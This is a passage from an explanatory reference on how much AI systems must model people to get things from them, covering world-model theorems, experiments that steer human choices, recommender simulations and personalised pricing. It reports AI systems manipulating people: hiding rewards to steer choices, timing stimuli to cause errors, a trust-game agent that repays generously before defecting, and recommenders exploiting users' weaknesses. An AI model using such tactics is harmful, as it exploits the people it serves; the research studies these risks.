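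The agent's regret, the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved, only has to stay within a limit. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

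### How an agent's choices give away its model

The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose an AI agent regularly asks a colleague to approve a certain kind of command, and she agrees 70% of the time. A tester who doesn't know this figure can work it out by having the agent choose between two goals for its next ten requests, either getting at most r approvals or getting more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and it makes the same request each time, so it can't change the odds.

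| r | Chance of at most r approvals | Chance of more than r approvals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The best possible agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 7, so the tester can infer that the colleague agrees about seven times in ten. An agent that only had to do half as well might switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving the tester a rougher estimate. The tester could reconstruct all the transition probabilities by repeating this for every state, action and response. The tester uses only the agent's choices, so the agent's policy must contain this information.

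Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For the colleague, P is 0.7, which gives these limits.

| Maximum goal depth n | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 percentage points | 65 percentage points |
| 101 | 7 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

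So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must have an accurate model if it can do that well on extremely long goals, but the guarantee of accuracy is weak for short goals.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare responses. If one person in a thousand would report a request to the police, the limit on the error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability. The agent might ignore these people entirely and still meet the theorem's conditions. An AI trying to deceive people would have good reason to learn about such rare responses, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

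Real agents are also likely to be good at some goals and very bad at others, which breaks the requirement that δ apply to every goal. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. The environment was tiny compared with an office, but the result suggests the theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on perfect consistency across goals.

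### Agents that look only one step ahead

The formula gives no limit when n is 1, because it then involves dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could fill this gap. If an agent's goals always concern the state immediately after its first action, they show, nobody can work out any of the transition probabilities from its choices, even if those choices are the best possible.

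This makes sense because the agent only has to know which action is best. If a short pitch is more likely than a demonstration to get an immediate sale, the agent gives the short pitch, whether that pitch works 90% of the time or 2%. It needs these success rates only when it has to combine several steps. A plan of ten steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time. If each step works only 70% of the time, the plan succeeds less than 3% of the time.

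Many systems that get attention or money from people are close to this case. For example, a program that picks one advert and scores a point if the viewer clicks has no later steps to plan for. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that a system can get value from people by trial and error, without a model of them.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. Richens and colleagues considered only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes shows that an agent that chooses partly at random must also have a model, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between two alternative goals by tossing a coin would always do at least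 half as well as possible, even though its choices would contain no information.

He also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the agent has to get either a certain number of approvals in a row or a single refusal. If the colleague approves 70% of the time, three approvals in a row have a 34% chance and one refusal has a 30% chance, so the best agent tries for the approvals. Four in a row have only a 24% chance, so it tries for the refusal instead. From these two choices, we can infer that the colleague approves between 68% and 72% of the time.

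The other extension is to environments that the agent can't fully observe, which matters for people because nobody can observe their moods and intentions directly. The theorem holds even if the agent can't observe anything, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. An agent that can't tell where it is can act at random until it happens to have made the right request ten times. The only choice that takes knowledge is the first one, between the two goals, which the agent can't make well without knowing the odds. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if speed counted.

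It can also fail if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than what is actually true. If everything always looks the same to an agent, it can do as well as possible at all such goals without knowing how the world works. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent must know in less extreme cases. This gap is important because firms mostly score their systems on what they can record. The theorem might require a very capable recommender to predict what will appear in its log, but not whether viewers will enjoy what they watch.

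### What the theorems imply about people

None of these theorems is specifically about people, and applying them to people is this reference's own reasoning.

The world-model theorems apply only to agents that can pursue many different goals and choose sensibly between them, so they do not cover an AI with one narrow goal. For example, a program that sells a single product can learn a script that asks for a name, an address and a card number in that order. The script has several steps, but the program always follows it for the same purpose. An observer could therefore learn from the program's behaviour only that the script works, not how customers would respond to a different request.

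An assistant that could recruit volunteers, get refunds, calm angry neighbours and win a manager's approval, in whatever order its user asked, would come much closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. It couldn't rely on a separate script for every combination. If it did nearly as well as possible on long sequences of such goals, it would have to contain fairly accurate information about how people respond at each step. This would be true even if it were trained with model-free methods, because the theorems don't depend on the training method.

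The requirement also applies to each transition separately. The tester can work out a transition's probability only if the agent can handle goals involving that transition. So an AI that is good at getting approvals must have information about approvals, but it may have none about what makes people donate blood. An AI that can get more kinds of things from people over several steps has to model more of their behaviour.

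The more finely the states distinguish people and situations, the more detailed the model must be. If the only states are "approved" and "refused", a single figure for everyone is enough. If the AI also has to succeed with each of fifty colleagues, it needs fifty figures. The mathematics does not determine which set of states fits a real task.

### Where people break the assumptions

The proof requires the agent to make the same request many times under the same conditions. This is possible in a communicating environment, where the agent can always return to an earlier state, but people may not allow it. Someone who discovers a fraud, for example, may never again believe the person or system responsible. If the colleague in the earlier example would never trust the agent again after one refusal, the agent would have only a 4% chance of reaching a tenth request.

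The theorem does not strictly apply to an AI that can permanently lose people's trust. But such an AI may need a model even more, because it can't rely on trial and error if one bad request ends the relationship. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about animals that must succeed at a task without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill them. This argument rests on practical necessity, so it is weaker than a proof.

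People's responses also change over time. They get tired of a joke, hear from friends about a trick, or find a new job and stop answering. One way to handle this is to include the past in the present state, so that "has refused twice this week" is a different state from "has never refused". But the number of states grows very quickly. If a colleague's answer depends on whether each of the last ten requests turned out well, there are 1,024 possible histories for her alone. An AI could not learn a separate figure for each one from experience, so it would have to find a pattern that covers them all.

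People also have limited patience. The agents in Cifuentes's proof can wander at random for as long as they like before making the next request, but people would soon stop answering an AI that annoyed them with random behaviour.

The theorems compare an agent with the best possible agent, which can't predict a coin toss either, so people's unpredictability need not put an agent at a disadvantage. If nobody could tell whether the colleague would agree on a particular day, an agent could still do as well as possible by knowing that she agrees 70% of the time. It would have a problem if people's behaviour followed patterns that it had had no chance to learn. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can be sure of succeeding at long tasks in a part of the world it can't learn to predict. An AI that understands machines much better than people should therefore be less reliable at long plans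 that depend on people.

### Having the odds is not having a theory of mind

A transition probability, like a recommender's prediction, doesn't include a reason. The 70% figure would be the same whether the colleague refuses some requests because she thinks they are dangerous or because she is hungry.

An agent with the right probabilities might not know what causes what. Suppose customers who shop late at night also accept higher prices. This could be because tiredness makes them careless or because people with well-paid jobs work late. An agent can achieve its goals in the existing shop without knowing which is true, as long as it knows what customers in each situation tend to do. If the shop starts closing at ten, the explanation matters, because tired customers would be more careful when shopping earlier, while well-paid ones would still accept high prices. According to Richens and colleagues,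 an agent provably needs more knowledge, including knowledge of causes, to cope with changed environments than to achieve new goals in the same one.

The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it when planning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers still use the term "world model" loosely, and that any policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. By Thobani's stricter standard, the information would count as a model only if the agent could use it as a prediction.

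There is still an indirect argument for a theory of mind, but it is inconclusive because the theorems require correct predictions without specifying how the agent makes them. In the earlier example of the postponed exam, a complete set of probabilities would have to include the right prediction for a viewer who hadn't heard about the new date, even if the agent had never encountered that situation. The agent could make this prediction by keeping track of her beliefs or by relying on similar cases, such as people who turned up for cancelled trains.

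## How much does an accurate model of human choice add?

An AI can get some things from people without predicting their behavior, but it may get more by predicting it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure the difference with a simple task in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options while a hidden system tries to steer them towards one.

### Steering people between two equal options

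*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) set out the task as a challenge to other researchers. A participant makes 100 choices between two options and learns after each one whether it earned her a small reward. Before each choice, the system decides whether each option will give a reward. Its goal is to get her to choose a target option as often as possible, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the session. A participant with no preference would choose the target half the time.

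Timing matters because the participant only sees the result of the option she chooses. If the system assigns a reward to the other option while she is choosing the target, she never sees it, and that option has one fewer reward left. A system that can predict her next choice can hide many of the other option's rewards this way, making that option look worse than it is.

A designer without a model of how people choose might rely on first impressions, putting all the target's rewards at the start of the session and all the other option's at the end. With such a model, the designer can have a computer search for a better schedule among the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible ones. Dan and Loewenstein compared these approaches on a simulated participant that used Q-learning, which, like the simple recommender described earlier, keeps a running score for each option and tends to choose the one with the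 higher score. The table shows how often the participant chose the target.

| What the designer relied on | Schedule fixed in advance | Schedule that reacts to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 55% | Not tested |
| The correct model | 64% | 70% |
| A wrong model | 53% | 52% |

The correct model improved on the rule of thumb by 9 percentage points, and reacting to each choice added another 6. The wrong model, a different theory of how people choose, did slightly worse than the rule of thumb. But the designer with the correct model had the exact rules that the simulated participant followed, and nobody has such rules for real people.

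### A model learned from 484 people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried the task on real people, using a model learned from data. They trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice, using records of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary reward schedules. The network processes a person's choices and rewards in order and keeps a list of numbers, ten in the version they used, that summarises what has happened to that person so far.

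They then trained a second system to steer the people the network simulated. This system received the ten numbers, decided which options would give a reward next, and scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. It learned by trial and error, but it practiced only on a model of people.

Finally, 157 new people did the task online. The network tracked each person's history while the second system placed the rewards. On average, these people chose the target 70% of the time. The network is an individual model because a person's choices change its predictions about that person, but it doesn't represent what anyone believes or wants.

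To find out how the system did this, the researchers watched it play against simulated people. In one session, it began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the system placed the other option's rewards where they would go unnoticed and rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other option without success. The system put a reward on the other option straight after each failed attempt, when the person was going back to the target.

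The 70% figure shows that the system could steer people, but not how much its model of their choices contributed. To learn that, we have to compare the system with others that had a worse model or none.

### What a wrong model costs

Dezfouli and colleagues built another steering system in the same way, but trained it on Q-learners instead of people. They then tested each system on both kinds of simulated participant. The table shows how often these participants chose the target.

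| Steering system built for | Tested on simulated people | Tested on simulated Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

With simulated people, the system did about 18 percentage points better with the right model than with the wrong one. The researchers didn't test the system with the wrong model on real people, so we don't know how large the gap would be for them.

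Assuming Q-learning was a reasonable mistake, since many researchers use it to describe how people learn. But different tactics work on a Q-learner. A few early rewards kept it choosing the target 70 to 80% of the time for the first half of the session, as long as the other option gave none. Near the end, the system used up the other option's rewards and rewarded the target more often to offset them. Even with the wrong model, the system got simulated people to choose the target more than half the time, presumably because hiding rewards works to some extent on anyone who learns from experience.

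The learned model of people was partly wrong too. The system got 76.4% from simulated people but only 70% from real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the data. More generally, they point out that the network was trained on people's behavior in ordinary conditions, and its predictions might be poor because the steering system could push people into situations not covered by its training data. They kept the network small partly to limit this problem.

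Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, describe the same risk for AI systems that cooperate with people. An AI that practises with a simulated partner can learn to exploit mistakes that a real partner doesn't make. In a video game where two players cook together, some AI players practised with partners that imitated a limited set of human games. When paired with simulated people, these players did worse than ones that had practised only with copies of themselves. In this case, assuming that people play like the AI worked better than learning from too little human data.

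Yang and colleagues improved the simulated partners by starting with a network that already played well and adjusting it to human data. This approach assumes that people play more like experts than like someone pressing buttons at random. AI players that practised with these partners did best. Profiting from people's mistakes is harder, because a system must identify exactly where people fall short of expert play.

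### Attention and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also used their method on a test of attention. In each of 350 trials, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar for one kind but not another. They had to press it in 90% of trials, so it was easy to press out of habit. The researchers trained a network on data from 770 people, and a second system used that network to decide when the rarer shapes should appear, but couldn't change how many there were.

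The system put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It had to avoid bunching them too closely, since people can stay alert for a short time. The 139 people who saw the shapes in this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw them in random order.

The system caused 23% more errors even though it received no information about how each person was doing. It relied entirely on how people in general respond. For this task, Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that tracked individuals, so the result doesn't show how much tracking would have added.

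Their third experiment was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some of it to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much of the tripled amount to return. Dezfouli and colleagues collected data on 232 people whose partner repaid them at random, trained a network on these data, and then trained an AI to play the partner.

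In any single round, the AI would earn the most by returning nothing. Repaying people made sense only if it led them to send more later, so the AI had to allow for how its actions would affect future rounds. The version trained to make as much money as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a person sent very little early on, it might return 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more from 209 people than the random partner had.

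The researchers used the same network to train a version that aimed instead for both players to earn the same amount. If a person sent 10 units, for example, the AI received 30 and could leave both players with 20 by returning 10. When 155 people played with it, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random partner or the money-making AI. When people sent very little, even this version at first returned more than a fair split required, because it couldn't balance the earnings unless they sent more.

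The trust game supports the argument that a model is most useful for plans with several steps, but it doesn't show that the AI needed such a detailed model. Dezfouli and colleagues compared the money-making AI with a random partner and with the fair version, but not with a simple rule such as repaying half until the last two rounds and then repaying nothing. Many people could come up with that rule without collecting any data.

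### The cost of practising on people

In principle, the steering systems could have learned by trial and error on real people, without a model. Dezfouli and colleagues decided against this because people take time to respond and the training would have needed too many participants. Yang and colleagues also considered it unfeasible to train their AI players with real people.

To choose the best steering system for the task with two options, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings and tested each at nine points during training, with 2,000 simulated sessions each time. These tests took 324,000 sessions, or 32.4 million choices, not counting the training itself. The team needed records of only 484 people to build the model that made this possible.

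Participants in Dan and Loewenstein's competition received 40 cents plus a cent for each reward. Paying 324,000 people around 65 cents each would cost about $210,000. This overstates the cost of working without a model, because researchers would surely test fewer versions on fewer real people. But even 3,240 people, a hundredth of that number, would be several times as many as it took to build the model.

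Some firms could easily collect 32.4 million responses. The Chinese short-video platform described earlier puts roughly 160 billion videos a day into its users' feeds, so it could collect that many in about 20 seconds. A firm of that size can learn a great deal by trial and error, but an office assistant that needs one particular manager's approval can't, because she would stop answering long before it had learned what works.

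A developer can also reuse a model when the goal changes. In the trust game, data from 232 people were enough to train both the money-making AI and the fair one.

Dezfouli and colleagues also mention batch reinforcement learning, in which a system learns directly from old records of what people did, without building a separate model to practise on or dealing with anyone new. They preferred to build a model partly because they could use it to see how the steering worked. A developer who wants to avoid experimenting on people therefore has a reason to collect data about them, but the AI doesn't necessarily have to turn those data into a separate model.

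### Mathematical models against rules of thumb

Dan and Loewenstein's competition tested more directly whether a mathematical model is better than a good understanding of psychology. Research teams submitted reward schedules for the two-option task, which they could base on mathematical models of choice or on general principles, such as the importance of first impressions. One track was for schedules fixed in advance, and the other was for programs that reacted to each choice. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

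Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that mathematical models were the most successful way to steer people. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE ("Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration"), a model that combines several tendencies in how people choose. It did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. This fits the earlier finding about wrong models, since Q-learning is also a mathematical model but a less accurate one.

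However, the best entry in the whole competition didn't use a mathematical model of choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a program built on the idea that people like to find a pattern and confirm it. The program first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the gaps again. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until she returns to the target. The program rewards the other option only when the target also carries a reward, or near the end of the session.

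Two slightly different versions of this program got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time on average, better than every other entry in either track.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the CATIE schedule was fixed in advance, while the pattern program could react. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, reacting added 6 percentage points by itself. The gaps reported by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues imply that the best fixed schedule got roughly 65%. Their team also entered a fixed schedule based on rules of thumb, which got about 64% according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a team member. That was not significantly different from the result of that track's winner.

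So among fixed schedules, the best rules of thumb roughly matched the best model. The same seems true of systems that react to each choice, since Dezfouli and colleagues' learned model got 70% and the pattern program 69.8%. These two figures come from separate experiments with different participants, so a small difference between the methods could have gone unnoticed. But they give little reason to think that a model learned from hundreds of people is much better than a program based on a clever idea about how people choose.

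Knowledge of people still matters, though. *Behind RaCaS* says that colleagues who tried out the team's early schedules kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The team realised that people enjoyed feeling that they could predict what came next, and built the program around this. The designers supplied the knowledge about people, as did the staff who told the recommender to show kittens. A developer can therefore do without a detailed mathematical model if somebody has the right insight, but none of the other teams performed as well, and an insight about one task may be useless for another.

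Participants also won fewer rewards by following the pattern. On average, those facing the pattern program won about 25 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options won 28, while the rest won 24.6.

In all of these experiments, each choice was worth a cent or less and the options had equal numbers of rewards, so people had little reason to resist. Steering people is probably harder when they care about the outcome. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research on "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented. Nudges had a negligible average effect once the analysis corrected for the tendency to publish only successful experiments.

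### Who can be steered

The averages also hide large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues re-examined this kind of steering in the two-option task and the attention test. They used even smaller networks, with four numbers instead of ten, so they could work out what the networks had learned. They then calculated the preference each person would settle into if the same thing kept happening, such as choosing an option and getting nothing.

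The steering systems influenced individual choices and also changed the preferences that people drifted back to. For unrewarded choices, this resting point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, or from a 44% to a 75% chance of choosing an option.

About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had been close to indifferent beforehand. George and colleagues could partly predict how susceptible someone would be from their resting point before the steering began, with a correlation of −0.60. That correlation needs some caution because, if a researcher measures susceptibility as the change from a starting point, random error in the starting point will make the two look related even if people don't really differ in susceptibility.

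George and colleagues propose using the same method to protect people. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's records and look for preferences that had shifted more than usual. The shift could have an innocent cause, such as better content, so the auditor would still have to investigate.

### A recommender with full knowledge of its user

The experiments above measure how often a system gets what it is rewarded for. Gorman and Armstrong also asked what happens to the user as the system learns more. In their simulation, a recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos each day and scores a point if the user watches it to the end.

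Five numbers describe how well a video fits what the user values, such as its genre and story. Five more describe tricks that can keep her watching, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, for her preferences and for her susceptibility to each trick. ΔR² is the sum of the squared gaps between the video and the user's preferences, and Δp² is the same sum for her irrationalities. The chance that she watches to the end is

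exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

and her gain from watching is

10 − 100ΔR²

A gain of zero means the video is exactly as good as whatever else she would have done with the time. The gain depends only on her preferences, so falling for a trick never benefits her. Suppose the recommender must choose between these two videos.

| Video | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance she watches to the end | Her gain if she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
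| A documentary she would enjoy | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| A mediocre thriller full of cliff-hangers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% | −10 |

A recommender that knows all ten of her numbers and scores points for finished videos will pick the thriller. One whose goal is to serve her preferences will pick the documentary, although she is much less likely to finish it.

Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation for 150 users and averaged the results. The recommender with full knowledge got users to finish about 77% of its videos. One that started with no knowledge of the user began at under 40% and improved as it learned. A recommender that always picked the video closest to users' preferences got them to finish 46%. The average gain to users was about −2.4 with the fully informed recommender and about +3 with the one that matched videos to their preferences.

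In this simulation, knowledge of the user roughly doubles the recommender's success. But even the recommender that starts without this knowledge has a model of people. It has the correct formula for how people respond, and it estimates the user's ten numbers by comparing her with 1,000 randomly generated people. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, users would finish only about 23% of videos picked at random. Much of the first day's success therefore comes from knowing what suits a wide range of people.

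The size of the loss to users also depends on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose. An average gain of −2.4 means that the fully informed recommender's videos had an average ΔR² of about 0.12, just past the break-even point of 0.1. If the formula for the gain started from 15 instead of 10, the same videos would leave users 2.6 points better off. The two recommenders would still differ by more than 5 points. That difference comes from their goals, since both had full knowledge of what users valued.

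### Knowing people's weaknesses and knowing their values

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their preferences, however powerful it is. They compared a recommender that starts out knowing only a user's preferences with one that starts out knowing only her irrationalities. Both got users to finish the same share of videos. The formula for watching treats the two kinds of knowledge exactly the same way, as Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge, so the simulation can't show that either gives an AI more power.

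Users were better off at first with the recommender that had access to their preferences. But this follows from the assumption that only preferences count towards a user's gain, so the simulation illustrates the claim without providing independent evidence for it.

The difference also disappears with time. Users become worse off as the recommender that starts with their preferences learns and uses the tricks that work on them, and better off as the one that starts with their irrationalities learns what they like. Both recommenders, and the one that starts with no knowledge of the user, approach the behaviour of the fully informed recommender. Hiding people's weaknesses from a system that can learn from their behaviour would therefore only delay the harm, unless someone also changed its goal.

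The delay could be short because, as Gorman and Armstrong point out, a system may already store information that it doesn't know how to interpret, such as the moment at which someone stopped watching. They simulated a recommender that learned one of a user's ten numbers, chosen at random, each time she rejected a video. It began no better than a recommender with no knowledge of the user, but soon did almost as well as a fully informed one. Learning all ten numbers would take about 29 rejections on average. The researchers gave the recommender the correct numbers, so the simulation shows how valuable the information would be but doesn't show that a real system could extract it from a log.

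A system can also profit from human mistakes that it has no information about. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which people sometimes clicked more because they were struggling to find what they wanted. A system rewarded for clicks would learn to cause this more often, even if it could not tell confusion from interest.

Their claim still has some support from the earlier argument that a system of limited power must offer people a decent trade if it knows only what they value. That argument holds if people can refuse an offer and be no worse off. But knowing what people value can be dangerous too. The captain in Locke's example makes no mistake when he pays 5,000 pounds for an anchor, because he values his ship and crew far more than the money. The seller can charge so much because he knows this and has no competitors. Sellers who set a separate price for each customer use the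 same kind of knowledge, and so do blackmailers, who have to know what their victims can't bear to lose.

Knowledge of people's irrationalities can also be used to help them. Gorman and Armstrong assume that someone who knew how a person behaves and how that behaviour departs from what she values could work out her values. A recommender designed to serve a viewer who finishes cliff-hangers without enjoying them would have to account for this, or it would mistakenly keep recommending them. In the simulation, the recommender that served users didn't have this problem, because the researchers supplied it with the users' values. A real one would have to infer those values from what people do and what they say they want, and Gorman and Armstrong point out that neither is a reliable guide.

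## Is knowledge of people in general enough, or must each individual be modelled?

A system needs at most a population model to treat everyone alike, but to treat people differently it needs information about each person, which takes effort to collect and which people may prefer to keep private. In the attention test described earlier, a system got people to make more mistakes without tracking any of them individually, whereas Netflix gets noticeably more viewing by using each person's history. Pricing can help explain why such cases differ, because the value of each piece of knowledge is easy to calculate.

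### What a seller gains from knowing its buyers

Suppose a seller offers a download that costs nothing to copy. The most a buyer would pay for it (her "value") is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. At a price of p dollars, a share 1 − p of buyers accept, so the seller earns p(1 − p) dollars per buyer on average. The best single price is 50 cents, which half of the buyers pay.

| What the seller knows | What it charges | Seller's average earnings per buyer | Buyers' average gain (value minus price) |
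|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A random price from $0 to $1 | 1/6 (16.7 cents) | 16.7 cents |
| How values are spread | 50 cents | 1/4 (25 cents) | 12.5 cents |
| Whether each buyer's value is above or below 50 cents | 50 cents or 25 cents | 5/16 (31.3 cents) | 15.6 cents |
| Which tenth of the range each buyer's value is in | Ten prices from 5 to 90 cents | 45.3 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Each buyer's exact value | That value | 1/2 (50 cents) | 0 |

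In the third row, everyone in the upper half pays 50 cents. The seller offers the lower half a price of 25 cents, and half of them accept. The seller therefore receives an average of 1/2 × 50 + 1/4 × 25 = 31.25 cents per person.

Knowing about buyers in general raises the seller's earnings by half compared with random prices, and knowing each buyer's exact value then doubles those earnings. The second gain is large only because buyers differ widely. If every value lay between 90 cents and $1, the seller could charge everyone 90 cents and lose no sales. Knowing each buyer's exact value would then raise average earnings per buyer only from 90 to 95 cents.

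### Differences that matter and differences that don't

The same comparison works for any action a system might take. Let u(a, x) be what the system gets by taking action a with a person of type x, and let E stand for the average over everyone it deals with. The most that individual knowledge can add is

E[maxₐ u(a, x)] − maxₐ E[u(a, x)]

The first term is the average result if the system picks the best action for each person, and the second is the result if it picks the single action that works best on average. The difference is never negative, because a system with information about each person can still pick the same action for everyone. It is zero if one action is best for everybody.

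Suppose a charity's chatbot can appeal for money with facts or with a story. Half of the people it talks to would give 30 pence after hearing facts and 20 pence after a story, and the other half would do the reverse. Using the same appeal for everyone raises an average of 25 pence per person, while matching the appeal to the person raises 30. Suppose instead that the second half would give 12 pence after facts and 10 pence after a story. The two halves now differ greatly in generosity, but facts raise more from both, so knowing who is generous would not help the chatbot choose an appeal.

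The system also has to be able to tell people apart. In the first version of the example, a test that identifies people's type correctly 70% of the time would raise 27 pence. But if only 2% of people prefer stories, using even a test that is right 95% of the time is worse than ignoring it. Among 1,000 people, the test would identify 19 of the 20 who prefer stories, but it would also misclassify 49 who prefer facts. The charity would give 50 people the wrong appeal, compared with 20 if it ignored the test.

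Modelling individuals is worthwhile when people differ in ways that change the best action, the system can detect those differences reliably enough to act on them, and the extra income covers the cost of collecting the information. Film recommendation meets the first two conditions, because people like different films and their viewing histories show which ones.

### Finding a good price by trial and error

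A seller doesn't have to know in advance how willingness to pay varies among buyers. In 2003, Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton analysed how well a seller can do by learning only from whether each buyer accepts the price. IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits their paper with starting research on this problem.

In one simple method, the seller chooses a few evenly spaced prices and keeps a running score for each, as the simple recommender did for each kind of video. The seller also adds a bonus to the scores of prices it has rarely tried. With more prices, one is likely to be closer to the ideal, but the seller takes longer to find it.

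Kleinberg and Leighton measured the seller's regret compared with a seller that knew the best single price from the start. As *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) explains, they assumed that each buyer's value comes independently from the same unknown distribution. Under some further conditions on demand, they found a method whose regret over T buyers is at most

C√(T log T)

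where C depends on the distribution. They also proved that no method can have regret that grows more slowly than √T. A seller has to charge some buyers the wrong price to find out that it is wrong.

Suppose C is 1 in the download example. With 10,000 buyers, the seller would lose up to about $300 of the $2,500 it could have earned, or 12%. With a million buyers, it would lose up to about $3,700 of $250,000, or 1.5%. A large seller can therefore get almost as much by trial and error as it could with a perfect population model. But without information about individual buyers, it can't average more than 25 cents per buyer, however many buyers it has.

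The seller could get past that limit without modelling anyone, by keeping a separate record for each type of buyer, such as people on phones and people on laptops. It would then be using information about individuals but still learning by trial and error. However, it would have fewer buyers from which to learn each price.

Learning is much faster if all buyers have the same value, or if the same buyer keeps coming back and her value doesn't change. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) reports that regret under Kleinberg and Leighton's method then grows only in proportion to log log T, which barely increases as T grows. Suppose the seller knows that a buyer's value is between 50 and 75 cents. It raises the price in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) until she refuses. It needs at most four steps and gives up at most 25 cents each time she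 accepts, so the search costs about $1 at most, plus one lost sale. It now knows her value to within a sixteenth of a dollar, and can repeat the process in steps of 1/256 of a dollar, and so on, until the remaining range is too small to matter.

This method is weak because it assumes the buyer answers honestly. If she notices that the price goes up whenever she accepts, she can refuse a price she would happily pay and wait for a lower one. A seller can learn the most about people who return often, but these buyers also have the most to gain by misleading it.

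People may still reveal how much they value something when misleading the seller would be inconvenient. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes how riders on apps such as Uber choose between paying the current price and waiting longer for a cheaper ride. A platform could use those choices to estimate how much each rider would pay to save time. A rider who wanted to look patient would have to spend a lot of time waiting.

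### Who benefits when a seller can tell buyers apart

In the table above, buyers gain when the seller learns which half of the range they are in, because people who couldn't afford 50 cents can now buy for 25. They lose when the seller learns much more than that. Charging buyers different prices for the same thing, which economists call "price discrimination", can therefore help or hurt buyers, depending on what the seller learns.

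In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) consider a seller with no competitors that knows how values are spread and then learns something more about its buyers. They prove that, depending on what the seller learns, any division of the benefits is possible as long as buyers don't lose overall, the seller earns at least as much as it would with its best single price, and the two sides together gain no more than trade could produce. In the download example, the seller must get at least 25 cents per buyer, and the total can't exceed 50 cents. Better information could therefore leave buyers with nothing or raise their average gain from 12.5 to 25 cents.

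A smaller example shows how buyers can benefit. Four people would pay at most $1 for a download, and eight would pay at most $2. If the seller has to set one price, it charges $2 and earns $16, and nobody saves anything. Suppose it then learns that seven of them have old phones, and that the seven are all four $1 buyers and three of the $2 buyers. It earns $7 from this group by charging $1, but would earn only $6 by charging $2. It still charges the other five people $2, so it earns $17 in total, and three people save $1 each. If it learned everyone's exact value, it would earn $20 and nobody would save anything.

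The theorem concerns what is possible. A seller that can choose what to learn has no reason to choose information that benefits buyers. Whether buyers gain in practice depends on what sellers can find out about them.

### An experiment with personalised prices

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested this with ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job applicants. ZipRecruiter charged small firms $99 a month when the project began. In September 2015, the researchers offered each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced subscriptions by only a quarter, so the company had been charging far too little to maximise its revenue.

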